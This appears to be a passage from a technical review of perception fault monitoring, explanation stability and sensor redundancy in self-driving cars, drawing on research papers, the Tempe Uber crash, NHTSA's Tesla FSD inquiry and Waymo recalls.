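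Accuracy also overstates how well the monitors work, because it counts every fault that a monitor correctly rules out. Antonante and colleagues report a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 67 per cent for the probabilistic version, so it failed to identify about a third of the faults. The simple rules were better at detecting whether anything was wrong, with an accuracy of 89 per cent compared with 77 per cent for the probabilistic version. They explain that the probabilistic version sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm, and recommend a simple rule for raising the alarm and the probabilistic graph for finding the cause.

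The training and test samples came from the same scenes, so the results are weaker evidence about new scenes. The paper's bound on the expected number of wrong decisions also assumes independent samples, but samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in one simulated drive are not independent.

A separate test used a scene absent from the training data, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 8.43 metres per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs with different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms. That leaves ample time to stop, but the monitor only diagnoses faults, so another part of the car would have to trigger the braking.

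As the vehicle got closer to the deer, the alarm stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. Their outputs agreed, so no test failed. The alarm resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view.

Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could take into account that an object outside the radar's view has probably not disappeared. A record of earlier disagreement would help, as in the stop-sign tests. They tested a version that links two successive moments, which raised overall accuracy from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. But two moments are probably too few to bridge a gap of several metres.

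#### Diagnosis without redundant sensors

In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) diagnose faults in a single camera without using an ensemble. They consider three faults: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged lens, and too little visible detail. They use simulations to predict the results that six tests of the camera's data would give under each fault, such as how many features the software can find in the image and how many of them stay in the same place.

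The method then updates the probability of each fault. Suppose all three are equally likely at first and the software finds few features. If that result has a probability of 0.4 in a fast-moving scene, 0.1 with a damaged lens and 0.8 with little visible detail, the updated probabilities are 31, 8 and 62 per cent respectively.

If the system still has trouble telling the faults apart, it can move the camera to get more information. When the camera turns, for example, damaged pixels stay in the same place in the image while the scene shifts. The system searches for the movement that best distinguishes the possible faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

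Han and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a spacecraft near an asteroid. All the methods they compared, including simple thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose the spacecraft's movements identified all the mild faults correctly. A car has much less freedom to turn just to diagnose a fault. The method also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. Because the probabilities of the listed faults always add up to 1, it would attribute an unlisted fault to one of them.

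A missed object is particularly hard to diagnose without a second sensor. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) points out that a checker that runs only when a network reports an object can find false detections but not missed ones. Comparing separate sensors avoids this problem as long as one of them detects the object, as the radar did with the deer.

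### Why the system chose an action

If the planner follows explicit rules, an engineer can trace an action back to the ensemble's list of objects. With a braking controller like the one Pham Cong and colleagues studied, the engineer can find the object that required the strongest braking and look up which members reported it. This is not possible with a single network that turns images directly into driving commands.

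One way to make such a network easier to interpret is a concept bottleneck, which requires the network to score a set of human-readable concepts and decide only from those scores. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) designed *DRIVE* to make these explanations more stable. The E stands for "Ensemble", but DRIVE is a single network trained with four additional loss terms, so it has no separate members whose outputs an engineer could compare.

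DRIVE starts from an earlier model called Driving through the Concept Gridlock (DCG), which works as follows:

1. Researchers collect sentences that describe driving scenes. Some come from the language model GPT-3.5 and others from people who described scenes in nuScenes.
2. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, converts each camera image and each sentence into a list of numbers.
3. The similarity between the two lists becomes the score of that sentence, or concept.
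4. Another network uses the scores from a sequence of images to predict the steering angle and the distance ahead.

The concepts with the highest scores serve as the explanation. Lai and colleagues found that small disturbances considerably changed which concepts scored highest. They measured this with top-k overlap, the share of the top k concepts that remain in the top k after the disturbance. If three of the top five concepts are the same before and after, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6.

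They then trained the network to minimise

L = L₀ + 100 × (E₁ + E₂) + 0.01 × (P₁ + P₂).

L₀ is DCG's original prediction error. E₁ measures how much the leading concepts differ from DCG's, and E₂ measures how much they change under disturbance. P₁ and P₂ do the same for the driving predictions. E₁ and E₂ use differences between the concepts' scores rather than the overlap, because the overlap changes in jumps, which ordinary training methods cannot handle. During training, the method searches for disturbances that increase these terms and adjusts the network to resist them.

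#### What the DRIVE experiments found

Lai and colleagues used recordings of commutes on one Californian highway. They disturbed the system by adding random noise to the images, replacing some concepts with synonyms, and adding random noise to the network's parameters.

| Disturbance | DCG: overlap | DRIVE: overlap | DCG: steering error | DRIVE: steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.336 | 2.317 |
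| Image noise of 0.08 | 0.336 | 0.489 | 2.574 | 0.667 |
| Image noise of 0.10 | 0.274 | 0.415 | 1.752 | 1.618 |
| 10% of concepts reworded | 0.295 | 0.415 | 3.287 | 2.580 |
| Parameter noise of 0.01 | 0.301 | 0.443 | 2.614 | 2.398 |
| Parameter noise of 0.02 | 0.325 | 0.453 | 42.622 | 10.372 |

DRIVE's explanations were more stable than DCG's under every disturbance. Most of the gain came from the two explanation terms, which alone raised the overlap under image noise of 0.08 from 0.336 to 0.472. Even with all four terms, the noise typically changed two or three of the five leading concepts.

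An overlap of 0.489 is hard to judge because the paper gives neither k nor the total number of concepts. If the network chose 5 leading concepts out of 20 at random, the expected overlap would be 0.25, close to DCG's lowest result. With 500 concepts, it would be 0.01.

DRIVE's steering error is 2.317 on clean images, 0.667 with noise of 0.08, and 1.618 with slightly more noise. The paper doesn't explain the drop to 0.667. Noise removes information from an image, so it should not reduce the steering error by 71 per cent. When Lai and colleagues trained DRIVE to predict steering and distance together, the steering error hardly changed, at 2.29 on clean images and 2.02 and 2.33 with noise. The figure of 0.667 is therefore weak evidence that DRIVE steers better in noise.

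DRIVE also had 40 more rounds of training than DCG, which had 200. The study doesn't test DCG with the extra rounds alone, so some of DRIVE's small lead on clean images may come from longer training.

None of the tests involved a missing camera, rain or an unusual scene. Random pixel noise is a mild disturbance compared with many sensor faults. DRIVE has no second sensor, so if mud covered the lens, both the driving decision and its explanation would depend on the same obscured image.

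#### Why a stable explanation can be unfaithful

Lai and colleagues describe DRIVE's explanations as faithful, but they measured only stability. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the output depended on. A network that listed the same five concepts for every image would have a perfect overlap of 1, but its explanations would be useless.

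The results with parameter noise show that the stability of a model's concepts can reveal little about its driving. When the noise doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, DRIVE's steering error more than quadrupled and DCG's rose 16-fold, but the overlap in concepts increased slightly in both models.

A high score also doesn't mean that a concept had much influence. Suppose a simple network multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results to decide how hard to brake:

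| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Car braking ahead | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

An explanation based on scores would list the clear motorway first, although the braking car accounts for most of the decision. It could mislead an engineer even if it stayed the same under any amount of noise.

Even a concept with real influence may have the wrong label. A "wet road" score might respond mainly to grey surfaces, which would make the explanation wrong on dry concrete. Keser notes that concept bottlenecks depend on good interpretable features and can lose important details. DRIVE's training could preserve such errors, because the term E₁ rewards explanations that match DCG's, whether or not those were right.

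To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene. They could change one concept's score, hold the others constant and measure whether the steering changes as the explanation implies. They could also edit the braking car out of the image and check whether both the concept's score and the braking fall. The LG-FiLM experiment with scrambled gate weights was an intervention of this kind. Lai and colleagues report no such test.

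### Whether the explanations help people

Antonante and colleagues expect fault identification to help designers decide which components to improve and help regulators trace the causes of an accident. Keser expects passengers to trust a car more if it immediately explains a sudden stop. Both expectations are plausible, but Antonante and colleagues tested only the monitor's accuracy, and Keser's paper is a doctoral research plan with no results. Lai and colleagues also justify their work by the need for public trust, but their experiments involved no passengers.

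No study seems to have measured whether explanations from a perception ensemble help engineers find faults faster or more reliably. Researchers could give engineers recordings with known faults, show the diagnostic results to only half of the engineers, and compare how many faults each group identifies correctly. The deer scene would be useful to include because an engineer might take the gap in the alarm to mean that the fault had cleared.

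Measuring only passengers' trust would be misleading, because a stable explanation may increase trust even when it is wrong, and a passenger who trusts the car when it is wrong may take over too late. A more informative test would measure whether explanations help passengers tell when the car is right and when it is wrong.

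## What deployed vehicles and accident investigations show

Vehicles in ordinary traffic encounter faults and unusual scenes that no researcher selected. However, nobody repeats the same drive with and without a second sensor, so it is hard to tell what redundancy contributed. Most public evidence comes from company announcements, recall filings and accident investigations, which usually describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

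### How deployed systems use redundancy

In 2019, NVIDIA's *DRIVE Labs* series described an ensemble of three neural networks that found the drivable path for a car with a human driver on standby. LaneNet predicted lane lines, PathNet predicted the edges of drivable paths whether or not there were lane lines, and PilotNet predicted the centre of the path from routes that human drivers had taken. A detailed map could serve as a fourth member.

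A moving car cannot check its perception against a correct answer, so NVIDIA measured confidence by how much the ensemble members agreed. The display drew the predicted path in green when the members agreed and in red when they disagreed. This measure was meant to help determine when the car should hand control to the driver.

NVIDIA called the networks' outputs "largely independent" because the networks differed in training data, architecture and the type of output they learned. These differences give some reason to expect the networks to fail under different conditions, since worn lane markings should affect LaneNet more than PathNet. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors, and NVIDIA's post gives no measurement of how often the networks failed together. The map differs most from the networks because glare cannot affect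 it, although roadworks can make it out of date.

NVIDIA's engineers set out to complete a 50-mile highway loop without the driver taking over. Success on one loop would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that requires a takeover once every 50 miles on average would still succeed about 37 per cent of the time.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis that combine cameras, lidar and radar. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo mentions a "full sensor suite" that detects vulnerable road users. It does not explain whether each sensor produces its own detections, so it is unclear from the report whether a Waymo car has an ensemble.

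Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The release notes for version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a single vision encoder that FSD shares with Tesla's robotaxis and humanoid robot. The cameras can have overlapping views, but they are not separate channels like those in Mobileye's design, because one encoder processes all their images.

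### The dispute over extra sensors

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe because contradictory data confuses the system. He considers this ambiguity riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) summarises his reasoning, but carries a notice that AI generated the article from public information. The article adds that Tesla fitted a high-resolution radar to some of its cars but abandoned it because radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

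Adding a less accurate sensor can make distance estimates worse if the system gives it too much weight. Suppose that a camera's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre and a radar's have one of 4 metres, and that the errors are independent. If the system averages the two estimates equally, its typical error is √(1² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 2.1 metres, about twice that of the camera alone. If it weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the radar gets a weight of 1/17 and the typical error is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera alone.

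The right weight for each sensor also changes with the situation, and a system can get it wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion with a lidar that covered only the road ahead did worse than a camera-only network. Musk's concern is therefore reasonable, but it is an argument more against combining sensors poorly than against having them. Removing a radar ends its conflicts with the camera, but when the camera is wrong, such a conflict is the only sign of the error.

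Manufacturers that add lidar argue that it covers conditions where cameras perform poorly. 试驾备忘录 reports that most leading Chinese carmakers treat it as a safety backup. It also reports that lidar's price has fallen far enough for cars costing about 100,000 yuan to carry it, which weakens the objection that lidar is too expensive.

Musk may have accepted part of this argument. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the website Electrek, claims that he overruled engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He reportedly wrote later in a private message that combining vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand account is accurate, the disagreement was partly about the quality of the radars then available.

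### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that the car combined data from radar, lidar and a camera. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

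*Blind Spot*, an account of the investigation on the website of deeplearning.ai, explains how the software lost the information it needed. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it reset her track, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The last seconds went as follows:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects an object |
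| 5.6 to 1.5 s | It changes the object's class several times and restarts the track |
| 1.5 s | It treats Herzberg as a stationary obstacle partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It recognises a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandons the plan |
| 0.2 s | It alerts the operator that the car is slowing down |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

Resetting a track matters because it discards the earlier positions needed to calculate an object's speed. For example, if a person is 6 metres from the car's lane, 4.6 metres away a second later, and 3.2 metres away a second after that, a tracker that keeps all three positions can calculate a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the person will reach the lane in 2.3 seconds. If it instead starts a new track at each position, it records three separate objects with no known motion.

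Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the changing labels, which contradicts the NTSB's finding. Either way, the system repeatedly detected something near the car's path but kept changing its classification. That instability was a warning, much like disagreement among the members of an ensemble, and a more cautious rule would have slowed the car without waiting for a stable label.

The NTSB found that Uber's system also could not use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision once it recognised the danger, and relied on the operator instead. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg. Had it immediately braked at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 11 mph instead of 39 mph. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber had disabled the emergency functions because they behaved erratically, so a measure meant to prevent false alarms made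 this collision more severe.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, which the NTSB described as removing a layer of safety redundancy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The remaining operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

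According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own retrospective estimate. If it is right, the sensors recorded enough data to prevent the crash, and the failure was in how the software used it.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's cameras

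In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which FSD had been active in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its perception and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

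They also show the weakness of a monitor that shares its sensors with the system it checks. FSD uses the camera images themselves to check whether they are still good enough, so dust that hides a car can cause both the detector and the monitor to fail. Radar might have detected the hidden car, but the investigation does not compare these vehicles with ones that used radar.

Tesla began developing an update to its monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which vehicles. Even if the technique works as described, it would not necessarily help in fog or dust.

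In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detailed evidence, including all materials related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers these materials relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The document's conclusions cannot be determined from its title alone, although the title is suggestive.

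Other requests in the letter may be more useful for judging redundancy. NHTSA asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone in 2021. Such tests could come close to a direct comparison with and without radar, although other parts of the software may have changed at the same time. It also asked for:

- the number of correct warnings, false warnings and missed warnings;
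- the time between poor visibility first appearing and the driver receiving an alert;
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections.

The last request shows that a camera-only system faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as an ensemble. Removing radar may prevent some false braking, but engineers still have to decide how much camera evidence the car needs before it slows down.

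Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and in December 试驾备忘录 still described the inquiry as under way. An engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require mileage data. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but it believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting.

### Waymo's recalls

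Six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026 show that a car with several kinds of sensor can still mishandle unusual scenes. The number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects how many were running the software, not how many made the error.

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Perception or planning |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still displaying its stop signals | Planning |
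| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | Planning |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Failure to retain earlier information |

The flooded-road incident is the clearest planning failure. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an unoccupied car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at reduced speed. Another sensor could have reduced the uncertainty about the water, but the car had already detected the hazard.

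In the school bus cases, the error arose between perception and planning. The cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then moved off because their software treated them as blocking it. Waymo traced this behaviour to a software release that had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. It finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025.

NHTSA opened a review of that correction on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The later incidents may not all have the same cause. In one from January 2026, a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no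 children were present, and the car drove on, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026).

The construction zone incidents are the strongest evidence of a perception failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said that in these events the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

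Lidar and radar can help a car locate a cone, but the car relies on software to recognize that a row of cones closes a lane. Every car with the same software can misinterpret the same scene. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. This is a common-mode failure across vehicles, so adding more cars to the fleet doesn't average it out.

Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 29 June, but similar events followed in the autumn. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service across the United States. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three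 more on 9 November, based on Waymo's filing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The signal still applied after the officer disappeared from view, so the system needed to retain it. The system in Tempe also failed to keep useful information it had gathered.

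NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributed them to either how its system detected the object or how it responded. A thin chain could be hard for several sensors to detect, but the filing does not identify which sensors detected each barrier, so we cannot tell from it whether the sensors failed together.

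### Why crash rates cannot isolate the effect of an ensemble

Waymo says that its vehicles have 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars, according to HeadTopics. Such a figure depends heavily on which human driving is used for comparison. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, and drove equally far on each, their overall rate would be 2.5. A driverless fleet that used only freeways and was exactly as safe as human drivers there would appear 60 per cent safer. A fleet confined to city streets would appear less safe than it was.

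The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's claim that it outperforms "statistically comparable human benchmarks". A fair benchmark would need to match the fleet's roads, driving conditions and definition of a crash. Even then, the result would measure the whole service, and Waymo's recalls show how many parts of that service can change safety without any change in the sensors:

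- After the flood, Waymo changed its maps and restricted operation in certain weather.
- After the construction-zone incidents, it temporarily restricted freeway driving, expanded remote assistance and updated the software.
- After the school-bus incidents, it changed how the cars decide when to move off.

Any of these measures could lower the crash rate without a change to the perception ensemble, if there is one. The 95 per cent figure may be good evidence that the service is safer than human driving, depending on how Waymo calculated it, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from using three kinds of sensor.

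A difference in crash rates between Waymo and Tesla would reflect supervision and operating area as well as sensors. Tesla's FSD has a human supervisor who can prevent a crash after the system fails, but may also stop paying attention. Waymo's cars have no driver on board and operate in areas the company selects.

### What companies do not publish

The recall filings omit much of the information an engineer would need to assess redundancy. In the four recall reports on barriers, school buses, flooding and construction zones, Waymo gave no answer in the field for the defect's cause. It described some causes elsewhere in the forms but did not specify what each sensor had detected. According to Bot Mutiny, the total number of school-bus incidents is also hidden from the public.

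TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas stopped on freeways and other vehicles hit them. The reports show that driver assistance was active, but Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the approved operating area. The cars could have stopped because of a false detection or as a safety response to a driver who had fallen asleep or become ill, but the public reports don't contain enough information to tell which.

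Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to publish how often separate sensors or models disagree, how often each misses an object that another detects, or how often all of them miss the same object. NVIDIA's 2019 post gives no such figures either. A company whose sensors or models produce separate outputs could count disagreements automatically from its driving logs. Shared misses cause no disagreement, so the company would need other evidence to count them, such as a collision, a later detection of the same object, or a person's review of the recording.
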